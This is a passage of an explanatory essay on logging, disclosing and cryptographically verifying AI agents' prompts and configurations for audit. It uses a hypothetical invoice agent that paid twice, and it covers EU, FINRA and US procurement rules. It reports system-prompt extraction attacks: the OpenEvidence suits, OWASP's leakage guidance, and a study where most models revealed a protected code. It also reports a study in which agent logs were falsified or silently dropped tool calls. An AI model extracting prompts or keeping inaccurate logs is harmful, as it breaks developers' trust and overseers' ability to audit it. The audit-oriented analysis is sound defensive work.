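Both articles apply only to logs "under their control", which excludes anything that only the model provider can record. The software firm has some leverage, because Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system provider needs. The firm could use that agreement to ask for notice of changes made under the same model name. It is doubtful that a small firm could get such a term from a large model provider.

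Two other provisions give the configuration record some legal weight. Authorities can request the logs under Article 21. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without a configuration record, the provider would struggle to show that it had complied.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

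The delay makes version histories more useful. With some exceptions, a system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only after a significant change to its design. A developer who wants to rely on this rule in 2028 will need to show how the system was designed in 2027.

**ISO/IEC 24970**, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is meant to supply the technical detail that Article 12 lacks. In 2025 it was still a draft, open to votes and comments from national standards bodies. Its scope covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Neither model versions nor prompts appear in the scope, which also sets no retention period. Standards are voluntary, but developers who follow one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to comply. If the final text listed the requested and returned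 model names, developers of high-risk systems would have a strong reason to log both.

### What financial supervisors suggest

Financial supervisors have addressed prompts and model versions more directly, though so far mostly as advice. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* in December 2025. The report's section on generative AI suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs for accountability and troubleshooting, and track which model version they used and when.

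FINRA also warns that reasoning over many steps can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, monitor its access to systems and decide where a person should supervise it.

FINRA's suggestions cover two important parts of the complete record but omit most of the rest, including sampling settings, tool definitions and the scaffold's version. It isn't clear whether "prompts" includes the system prompt or only what an employee types. A firm could follow the advice and still fail to record a thirty-second time limit. "Which model version was used" is also ambiguous for an agent. A firm that logs only the requested name may believe it has complied, even if that name is an alias that now points to a different version.

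FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements, but existing rules still apply to whatever a firm records. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, and FINRA's Rule 4511 sets a six-year period for records that FINRA itself requires when no other period applies. Whether either rule covers a prompt log depends on the log's content. A model-drafted email to a client is a business communication if the firm sends it, but the tool definitions given to the model probably are not.

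In a May 2024 statement on AI in investment services for private clients, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said that firms' records should cover how the AI contributes to decisions, which data sources and algorithms it uses, and any modifications over time. A change to a system prompt or scaffold would fit the broad term "modifications" better than it fits FINRA's "model version". But ESMA doesn't say whether a firm must be able to link each piece of advice to the configuration that produced it.

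| Instrument | What it requires | What it suggests or leaves room for | What it doesn't mention | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Any field that serves those purposes, including model names | Settings, prompts, tool definitions, scaffold version | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | System and software versions, third-party components, changes, dated tests | Prompts and tool definitions as part of the design | Values in force during a particular run or call | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
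| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Nothing by itself, since it is voluntary | A common structure for logged events | Model versions and prompts, in its stated scope | None in its stated scope |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Nothing new | Prompts, outputs, model version and dates of use, agents' actions | Settings, tool definitions, scaffold version | None of its own; often three or six years under older rules |
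| ESMA's 2024 statement | Nothing new | Algorithms, data sources, modifications over time | A record for each model call | None of its own; five years for client communications under EU law, or seven if the supervisor asks |

### How long each record lasts

Differences in retention periods can affect whether an investigation is possible. By default, Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days without activity. Under the same limit, the invoice agent's log of March 3 would be deleted on April 2, probably before the furniture maker's quarterly reconciliation. Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, it would last until early September.

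Six months is also short for the third use of a configuration record, which is checking whether a system matches the one somebody approved. If the finance director approves an agent in January and a supplier disputes a payment in November, the log of the trial could legally have been deleted in July. The AI Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so the signed test report would still exist, but nobody could check it against the configuration the scaffold used in the trial.

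By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't allow companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and prompts that include invoices contain a lot of personal data. A developer can largely avoid the conflict by storing the configuration separately from the messages, then keeping the configuration for ten years and deleting the messages after six months or a year. The bookkeeper's supplier notes need more care because the scaffold treats them as configuration, but they may well include the name and phone number of someone at the timber yard.

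## Why developers withhold prompts, and the replies

The software firm that built the invoice agent could keep every prompt for ten years and still refuse to show one to the furniture maker. Arguments about prompt secrecy often mix up three different acts:

- **Recording:** the firm saves the prompt in its own log.
- **Showing:** the firm lets a particular customer, auditor or court read the prompt, usually on conditions.
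- **Publishing:** the firm lets anybody read it.

A developer may have a good reason not to publish a prompt but no reason not to record it. If the customer holds the agent's logs, however, a scaffold that writes the rendered prompt there also reveals it to them. A developer that objects to this can store the prompts on its own systems and put only a reference in the customer's log.

### Prompts as know-how

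A prompt that handles a difficult job well may take months of trial and error to write, but a competitor who sees it can copy it in seconds. The developer rents the language model, and its rivals can rent the same one, so much of what the developer sells is the text and code around the model. The developer also can't undo publication once rivals have read the prompt.

US government contractors made a related argument in 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause on language models. The draft would reserve custom developments made under a contract for the government's exclusive use. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that this could include a contractor's prompt libraries and general methods,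 and would discourage investment. The Coalition was objecting to the loss of ownership, which is worse than having to show a prompt because a contractor that shows a prompt can still use it.

Under US law, a trade secret must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A dispute between two medical AI companies raised the question of whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

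In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search tool for medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts. It accused Pathway of trying dozens of times to trick the tool into revealing some of its most valuable code, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025). Bloomberg Law reported that the target was the system prompt and that the complaint also accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to get access. In June, Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling it speculation meant to stifle competition. It argued, among other things, that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

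The court never decided that point. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and in October OpenEvidence withdrew the suit without giving up the right to sue again (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence planned to continue in a separate suit against Doximity, but later dropped its trade-secret claims there too. The judge let it proceed with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*). In a third suit, which was settled, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to obtain information (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

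According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, the Pathway case has not yet settled the main questions, including whether a competitor who obtains a prompt by asking the model for it has used proper means. Bloomberg Law noted that if a model easily reveals its prompt, that may be evidence that the prompt isn't secret. The claims that survived against Doximity don't depend on secrecy, so a firm may get more protection from its terms of service than from trade-secret law.

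These are not reasons to leave prompts out of logs. A company that sues over a stolen prompt has to show what the prompt was at the time, and a dated log is good evidence of that. Showing a prompt to an auditor who has promised confidentiality doesn't normally end its legal protection.

### Whether secrecy protects a safeguard

The invoice agent's prompt states a payment limit, and the scaffold requires human approval for any payment above €10,000. A dishonest supplier who knew that figure could split a false bill for €18,000 into two of €9,000.

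OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists similar dangers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. One example is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains the daily transaction limit. In another, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids certain actions and then writes inputs that bypass the prohibitions. But OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control, to keep passwords out of it, and to enforce limits in code outside the model. Attackers can work out many of the rules without seeing the prompt, by using the application and watching how it responds.

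Prompts also leak often. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make 363 language models reveal a short code that their system prompts told them to protect, and 296 (82%) did. That is the share of models that revealed the code at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Revealing a short code is also probably easier than reproducing a long prompt word for word. But the same paper cites an attack that worked on 31 of 36 commercial AI applications, with consequences that included stolen prompts. It also describes public collections of prompts that outsiders extracted from Cursor, Devin and more than 30 other products, with details of how those products connect to their tools.

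These results are a good reply to a developer who relies on a chatbot's prompt staying secret. They apply less to the invoice agent, because a supplier never talks to it and sees only which invoices it pays. OWASP's advice doesn't fully deal with the €10,000 limit either. Even if the scaffold enforces the limit perfectly, a supplier who knows it can stay below it. Banks keep some fraud rules confidential for the same reason.

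The software firm can solve this without hiding the whole prompt. If the limit is a variable, the firm can publish the template with the figure left blank and keep the figure in the private log, where the finance director or an investigator can read it.

Leaked prompts don't give customers a usable record. The model may have reworded or invented part of the text, and whoever posted it may not know which version it came from. So when a developer says that everyone can already read the prompt online, that doesn't help a customer who needs to know what the agent received on March 3.

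### Customer data and the burden of disclosure

The rendered prompt from the double payment contains the furniture maker's name, its payment limit and the bookkeeper's notes on the timber yard. Publishing it would expose information about people who never agreed to that, and could breach data protection law. This is a decisive reason to withhold rendered prompts but a weak one for withholding templates, which leave those details blank. Templates still need to be checked before publication, because developers sometimes include worked examples taken from real customers.

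A firm that records the rendered prompt also holds this data, so it has to restrict access and delete the text on schedule. The GSA draft creates a more difficult case because it calls for audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". It counts system prompts as government data if the government submits them or someone creates them for the government, but excludes material that the contractor developed independently.

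If a federal agency used the invoice agent with instructions written for that agency, the draft, read literally, would keep those instructions out of the audit log. The draft would also require contractors to preserve all relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but the preserved logs would lack the instructions. The agency could avoid this problem by keeping the rendered prompts in storage it controls and having the contractor's log include a reference to them. An investigator would then ask the agency for the text.

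The work involved is a serious objection to publishing prompts frequently. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 releases a week for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If a lawyer needs half an hour to check each release's prompts for customer data and trade secrets, that takes more than six hours a week, which a small firm may not be able to afford. Publishing less often would cost less, but the public text would usually be out of date.

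Recording a prompt doesn't require a lawyer, and prompts take up little storage if the scaffold saves each version once. The Coalition did argue that recording the model's name was enough, and that it would be unworkable for employees who use commercial AI tools for their own work to log every use, as the draft would require. That objection is fair for people who paste text into a chat window, but a scaffold writes its log automatically.

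### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Some companies publish prompts regularly, which weakens the claim that publication is impractical. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024, with a date for each version. Ezell and colleagues used that history to trace an instruction about news events to September 2024. After the first public controversies over Grok's prompts, xAI began publishing them in May 2025 on the code-sharing site GitHub, where readers can compare them with earlier versions.

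The published texts are less than a complete record:

| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | System prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps | Prompt templates for the Grok assistant and the Grok bot on X |
| Not covered | Definitions of tools such as web search; text added to API requests | The values that fill the templates; text added by other code |

An agent developer mostly needs the text in the "Not covered" row, because the app's prompt doesn't reveal what the API adds to the developer's own requests. Only the provider can record that text and show it to an investigator.

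Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a published prompt is current. A date shows when the company released the text, but the company may have changed the prompt since, or may be testing another version on some users. Even a current published prompt can be incomplete. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that separate code had added. A user who saved an answer therefore needs the company to confirm which prompt produced it.

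Anthropic and xAI also train their own models, so a rival who copies their prompts still lacks the main product. The software firm has no such protection. Anthropic's and xAI's practice is good evidence that large model companies can publish prompts, but weaker evidence that small agent developers can do so without losing business.

### What US agencies can ask to see

The US government has made prompt disclosure part of its purchasing policy, though its concern is political bias in models rather than accidents. The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Vendors may meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so they can comply without showing the prompt.

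The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) implemented the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo with two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always request an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and summary documents about the model, system or data. An agency that needs more can request further information, including system-level prompts and any prompts that a reseller has added to someone else's model. The OMB also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

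| Document | Status | What it says about system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | In force | Disclosure is one of several ways to show openness about ideological judgments |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Expires after two years unless extended | Agencies may ask for them but don't have to |
| Energy Department clause, April 2026 | For the department's new AI contracts, with some exceptions | Contractors must describe them on request |
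| GSA draft, June 2026 | Proposal | Contractors don't have to disclose trade secrets |

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, includes a clause covering prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour, but the contractor only has to give "information sufficient to describe" them. A description might satisfy an official who wants to know whether a prompt favours a political party. It would be of little use for investigating a double payment, because a summary such as "the prompt tells the agent to pay due invoices promptly" leaves out the exact wording and wouldn't show that a sentence had disappeared. The clause also requires advance notice of some material changes, such as changes to safety policies, but doesn't list system prompts among them.

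Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the trade-secret exemption in the GSA draft. How much a contractor could withhold under it depends partly on whether a prompt can be a trade secret, which the OpenEvidence suits left open. The GSA's Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), presented the text as a draft, open for comment until August 3, before any formal rule.

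An article in Lawfare criticised the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate their own performance. Access to the full prompt would partly address this, because an agency could then compare the vendor's assessment with the instructions. The rules in the table cover what a vendor discloses about its product, but they don't require it to say which prompt was in use when the model produced a particular answer.

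### Ways to show a prompt without publishing it

The software firm has several options if the furniture maker asks to see the prompt after the double payment.

**Redaction** means removing the sensitive parts and handing over the rest. It works well for names and bank details, which rarely explain why an agent paid twice. But the developer chooses what to remove and may have an interest in the result. A firm that cut the end-of-day instruction as "proprietary" would hide a possible cause. Similarly, OpenAI removed the reasoning budgets from METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which left outsiders unable to judge how much those budgets mattered. A redacted record should at least mark where each cut is, how long it is and why the firm made it, so that a reader can dispute it.

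**Access under confidentiality** lets an independent expert read everything and report only the findings. The firm could bring the expert to its office, show her the January and March prompts, and forbid her to take copies. She might then tell the furniture maker that a warning about timeouts had disappeared from the payment tool's description, without revealing the rest. The furniture maker has to trust her, so it should have a say in choosing her. Under the EU AI Act, authorities that obtain documents or logs from a provider must protect trade secrets.

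**Escrow** means depositing material with a neutral third party, which releases it only on agreed conditions. Software customers already use it for source code, in case the supplier goes bankrupt. The software firm could deposit its templates and tool definitions with each new version, and the agreement could allow disclosure after a disputed payment above a certain amount. The deposit would survive if the firm closed or deleted its own copies. But the agent may have run with different templates or tool definitions, so somebody still has to compare the deposit with the run's log. The firm also pays for the service, which may not be worthwhile for an agent that handles small sums.

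Once there is a lawsuit, a US court can order a company to produce its prompts under a **protective order** that lets only the other side's lawyers and experts read them. This answers much of the trade-secret objection to showing a prompt in court, though the owner may still worry about an expert who also advises competitors. The court can't order anyone to produce text that nobody saved. Parties in US federal courts must preserve relevant electronic records once a lawsuit is foreseeable, so a firm should suspend automatic deletion as soon as a customer makes a serious complaint.

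A developer could also keep the prompt's wording private by giving the customer only a hash of it, but the customer would then be unable to read the prompt.

### Which objections hold

| Objection | Against publishing | Against showing under conditions | Against recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts are valuable know-how | Strong for small firms that rent their model | Weak if the reader is bound to secrecy and isn't a competitor | None |
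| Attackers can use them | Strong for limits and thresholds, weak for most other text | Weak | Weak, if the firm protects its log |
| They contain customers' data | Decisive for rendered prompts, weak for clean templates | Calls for redaction | Calls for limited access and timely deletion |
| Disclosure is a burden | Fair for frequent releases | Fair if requests are frequent | Negligible when the scaffold does it |

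The software firm can therefore reasonably decline to publish its prompts. But after the agent has paid €8,200 twice, the firm has a much weaker case for refusing to let an independent expert read them, because confidentiality terms can meet most of its concerns.

The only serious obstacle to recording is a law or contract that forbids the developer to keep the prompts, as the GSA draft might for those written for an agency. Even then, the customer can keep a copy. The firm would do well to settle who will keep the prompts before the agent starts work. Otherwise each side may assume the other is saving them, and neither may have them when investigating an error such as an invoice paid twice.

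## Whether a hash can stand in for the contents

A developer that won't show a customer its prompt can offer a hash of the prompt instead. How much the hash helps the furniture maker depends on what she wants to find out and whether anyone still has the text.

The usual hash function is SHA-256. It takes data of any length and returns 32 bytes, which people normally write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives an unrelated one. The hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273ff34fce1, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a265e16ee. Two texts could in theory share a hash, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash, other than guessing texts and hashing each one.

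Some agents already log hashes. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an AI research assistant that keeps a lab notebook, logs SHA-256 hashes of files, so a matching hash shows that a file has the same contents as the one the log refers to.

### Pointers and substitutes

The scaffold can save the contents once in a separate store, filed under their hash, and write only the hash in the log. An investigator looks up the hash to get the contents, then hashes them again to check that nobody has altered them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this design for agents that work on long tasks. For example, when the scaffold replaces a conversation with a summary, the log keeps a pointer to the full transcript together with its hash.

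A hash can also replace contents that the developer doesn't share or doesn't keep. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), the Internet-Draft in which each record contains a hash of the one before, uses hashes this way to protect privacy. The format bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores their hashes instead. It also requires a hash of each tool call's parameters and recommends a single hash of the agent's configuration at the start of a session. Developers may keep the raw data in a separate system but don't have to.

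In this format, the double payment would appear as two calls to the payment tool with the same parameter hash, the first with the outcome "timeout". The investigator could conclude that the agent had sent the same payment twice. If the configuration hash differed from the one in January, she would learn only that the configuration had changed.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a complete raw transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe". That is reasonable for the paper's subject, a server checking whether a tool call is authorised. But an investigator trying to find out why the model paid twice needs the text of the model's input.

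Saving space is a poor reason to keep only the hash. Suppose the software firm's agent grows to 64 KB of prompt and tool definitions and makes 50,000 calls a day for all the firm's customers, and the firm releases ten new versions a week.

| What the firm stores | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the text with every call | 3.2 GB | 1.2 TB |
| A 32-byte hash with every call | 1.6 MB | 584 MB |
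| The text of each version, once | 91 KB on average | 33 MB |

With pointers, the firm needs the second and third rows, which total about 617 MB a year. Leaving out the text would save only 33 MB of that.

The time this takes is negligible too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for an action log in which each entry contains the previous entry's hash. For 50,000 events a day, that is 2.4 seconds of computing and 26 MB.

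If someone deletes the stored contents, only the hash in the log remains, so the firm should keep the contents for at least as long as the log that refers to them.

### When equal configurations have different hashes

Scaffolds and APIs usually exchange settings as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Two programs can write the same settings differently:

- `{"timeout": 30.0, "effort": "medium"}`
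- `{"effort":"medium","timeout":30}`

Two software libraries can write the same settings as different bytes, which produce different hashes. An investigator might then think that somebody had changed the agent when the firm had only switched libraries.

A canonical encoding solves this by providing a single agreed way to write any given data. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the names, writes each number in one form (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the result as UTF-8. The first example above then becomes identical to the second. The RFC is informational, not an official internet standard, but Sharif's draft requires its encoding and *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* recommends it.

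The canonical encoding deliberately preserves some differences:

- **The order of a list.** This suits tool definitions, because the order can affect which tool a model picks.
- **Characters that look the same.** A program can write "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The model may receive different tokens, so the difference is worth detecting.
- **Missing values.** A request that omits the reasoning effort has a different hash from one that sends the default, even if the model behaves the same way for both.

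A hash can also hide a real difference. The encoding treats numbers as most web browsers do, so it can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. A seed of 9,007,199,254,740,993 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992, so runs with those two seeds could have the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

The scaffold should hash the exact bytes of the rendered prompt it sends, because an extra space or line break reaches the model.

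The invoice agent's rendered prompt includes the date, so its hash changes every day, and the hash from March 3 could never match one from January. If the finance director received an alert whenever the hash changed, she would get one every morning and soon ignore them. The firm should hash the template and the variables separately, so that she can compare the templates alone.

The hash of the rendered prompt is still worth logging because it can expose a faulty reconstruction, such as one that contains the wrong date.

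Variables also affect storage. If the template included the time to the second, nearly every call would produce a different prompt. Saving each rendered prompt whole would again take up to 3.2 GB a day, so the scaffold should save the template and the variable values separately.

### Finding the part that changed

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a composite hash for data-analysis sessions that covers the list of software components, the output, the user's script and the configuration. The hash ties an output to a particular set of software and settings. If two hashes differ, a reader can't tell which of the four parts changed. Because the hash includes the output, two sessions with the same configuration but different results will also have different hashes.

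*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) keeps separate hashes for the agent's program, the wrappers around its tools, and any skills or packages it loaded. Applying this approach to the invoice agent's whole configuration might give the following record. The hashes are invented, and the table shows only their first four characters.

| Part | January trial | March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Template | a41f | a41f |
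| 2. Variables: date, operator's name, payment limit | 07c2 | e95b |
| 3. Supplier notes | 3d10 | 88f6 |
| 4. Tool definitions | 5be9 | c27a |
| 5. Model name and settings sent | 1f73 | 1f73 |
| 6. Scaffold commit and lock file | b608 | 42de |
| 7. Feature switches | 9ac4 | 9ac4 |
| 8. Settings fetched from the server | 60e1 | d83b |

The date explains the change in the variables, and the bookkeeper can explain why her notes changed. That leaves the tool definitions, the scaffold and the fetched settings for the investigator to ask the firm about. She can't tell from the hashes whether someone deleted a warning or corrected a typing error.

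Logging eight hashes with every call takes eight times as much space as logging one. A **Merkle tree**, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, reduces them to a single hash without losing the detail. The scaffold builds it as follows, where ‖ means "followed by":

1. It hashes each part, which gives *h*₁ to *h*₈.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: *h*₁₂ = SHA-256(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈.
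3. It does the same with the results: *h*₁₂₃₄ = SHA-256(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄) and *h*₅₆₇₈ = SHA-256(*h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈).
4. It hashes the last pair to get the root, SHA-256(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈).

The scaffold logs the 32-byte root with every call and saves the lower hashes once for each distinct configuration. A change in any part changes the root. To find the change, the investigator compares the two roots and follows only the branches that differ down the tree. A plain list of hashes would work just as well for eight parts, but the tree would help with an agent that has a thousand tool definitions.

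The tree also lets the firm show one part and keep the others private. Suppose the firm sent the furniture maker the root on March 3, and she later asks for the tool definitions. The firm sends her the definitions along with *h*₃, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. She hashes the definitions to get *h*₄, then combines it with the three hashes in turn. If the result matches the root she already has, the firm has not substituted different definitions since March 3, and she has not seen any of the other parts. For a tree of 1,024 parts, she would need ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

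### Guessing the contents

If the firm revealed the template in the same way, it would have to include *h*₂, the hash of the variables. Anybody who knows the date and the operator's name would then have only the payment limit to guess. If the limit is a multiple of €100 up to €100,000, it has 1,000 possible values. Sharif estimates that one SHA-256 hash takes about 0.01 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, so an attacker could try all 1,000 in about a hundredth of a second and find the limit that produces *h*₂.

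The attack works on any value with few possibilities. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* gives the example of a person's age, which has 83 possible values between 18 and 100.

Sharif's draft is vulnerable to guessing because its hashes include no secret. A payment's parameters are mainly an amount and a recipient, which an outsider can often guess. In the draft's example, a payment agent transfers £500, and the hash of the transfer's parameters begins d4735e3a265e16ee, as does the hash of the single character "2". The hash for the preceding sanctions check begins like that of an empty text. Both are evidently placeholders, but they show how easy guessing can be, since anyone can identify them by hashing a few short texts. Sharif does accept that a hash may count as personal data.

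A long prompt is safe from guessing if nobody outside the firm has read it. But prompts often leak, and an outsider then has to guess only the variables.

The remedy is a commitment:

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the text and *r* is a random value of fixed length that the firm keeps secret. The firm gives the customer the commitment *c* at the time of the run. To open it later, the firm reveals *r* and *m*, and the customer checks that they produce *c*. Until then, an attacker testing a guess at *m* also has to guess *r*. If *r* has 128 random bits, trying every value at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10¹⁹ years. The firm can't substitute a different text either, because it would have to find another text and random value with the same hash.

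*RFC 9901* turns this idea into a format for signed data such as digital identity documents. Each field the holder may want to withhold has its own salted hash, a hash that includes a random value. The holder can then show an address and withhold a birthdate. In the same way, the firm could reveal the thirty-second waiting time without revealing the amount above which a payment needs approval. If the firm uses a Merkle tree, it should add a random value to every part before hashing it.

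If the firm loses *r*, it can no longer open *c*, so it should store *r* with the text. If it later has to erase the bookkeeper's notes, it can destroy *r* along with them, and nobody can then use the remaining commitment to test guesses about their contents.

The firm must also choose how often to change *r*. If it uses a new value each time, identical configurations have different commitments, so the furniture maker can't tell whether the configuration changed between January and March without the firm's help. If it reuses *r* for the same part and customer, she can check this herself. But opening one of those commitments reveals *r*, which lets her test guesses against the others, so the firm should then switch to a new value.

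### Whether the hashed configuration is the one that ran

A matching hash shows that a text is the same as the one somebody hashed, but not that the agent used it. For example, if the firm's release system hashes the settings file in its code repository, the hash stays the same even if the scaffold fetches a different waiting time from the settings server.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a hash gives little protection against a false record. They added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own log, then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

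A log can be false even when nobody is dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran the coding agent SWE-agent unmodified and found tool calls missing from its logs in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. For example, when the model requested several tools at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

Digital signatures show that the holder of a particular key issued a record, so the firm can't later deny that it did. This works only if the key is well protected. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that checks the hash of every agent definition before installing it. By default, the key that protects its list of installed files comes from information on the same machine, so a hostile program running under the same user account could forge a valid stamp.

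**Trusted timestamps** come from an outside service, which signs a hash and the time it arrived without seeing the contents. If the firm obtains one on March 3, it can't write a more flattering configuration in June and claim that it dates from March. But it could have two configurations stamped on March 3 and later produce whichever suits it.

**Public append-only logs** make that harder, because anybody can read the entries and check that none has been removed. If the firm must publish one entry for each run number, a second entry for run 20517 would stand out. With 50,000 calls a day, the firm can combine the day's hashes in a Merkle tree, publish only the root, and later use 16 hashes to prove that any one call belongs to the tree. The log should be outside the firm's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own domain can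 give evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

None of these three methods would have exposed the falsehoods in aider's log, because the log already contained them when aider hashed it. Dai and colleagues exposed them by comparing the log with a second record that aider couldn't alter. Their test environment logged every request to the model and every reply, along with the processes started and the files changed. In their strictest test, with every rule fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may differ for longer runs.

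They also retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the second record byte for byte. This suggests that if the provider still has its copy of the invoice agent's request from March 3, the investigator can hash the prompt in it and compare the result with the firm's log. The check for invented entries didn't cover the prompts that a scaffold writes, so this use is untested.

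**Hardware attestation** produces evidence on the machine that runs the software. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read or modify. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote customer can then compare the measurement with the one she expects.

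Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran an open-source safety filter and the agent together in an isolated area. With each response, the user could get a signed document containing the filter's measurement and a hash of the input and response. Their tests caught every change they made to the filter's code, the signed document or the response. Generating and checking responses took 34% longer on average, and the larger machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, which would add about $130 a month for a single invoice agent.

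The design doesn't record the agent's configuration, though. The developer loads the private agent, including its system prompt, after the processor has taken the measurement, so the signed document is valid whatever the prompt contains. The open-source code could compute a commitment to the prompt, tool definitions and settings as it loads them, and include it in the signed document. The furniture maker would then have good evidence that the committed configuration was the one loaded. She would still know nothing about the model, which in the experiment was GPT-5.1 behind OpenAI's API.

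Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design that covers the prompt. A public agency uses a language model to help assess grant applications and wants to keep its scoring rules from the applicants. For each application, the system produces a signed record that links the application's hash, the evaluation, and a measurement of the model and the rules. An auditor can confirm which prompt template and scoring rules the agency used without the agency having to publish either. Bicakci stresses that this does not certify that the decision was good. Zero-knowledge proofs could show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model, but Bicakci thinks they require far too much computation for large language models.

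The hardware method also limits attestations. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". The measurement is useful only if somebody has audited the source code and other people can rebuild exactly the same program from it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch. If the invoice agent fetched its thirty-second limit an hour after launch, the measurement would be the same as with a limit of 120 seconds.

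### A deployed system

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple combines attestation with a public log in the servers that handle the more demanding Apple Intelligence requests. Apple commits to publishing measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log. Before sending a request, a user's device checks the server's attestation, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Devices would therefore refuse to send data to a server running a version that Apple had not logged.

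Outsiders can inspect the releases. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple made the tools available to all researchers in October 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

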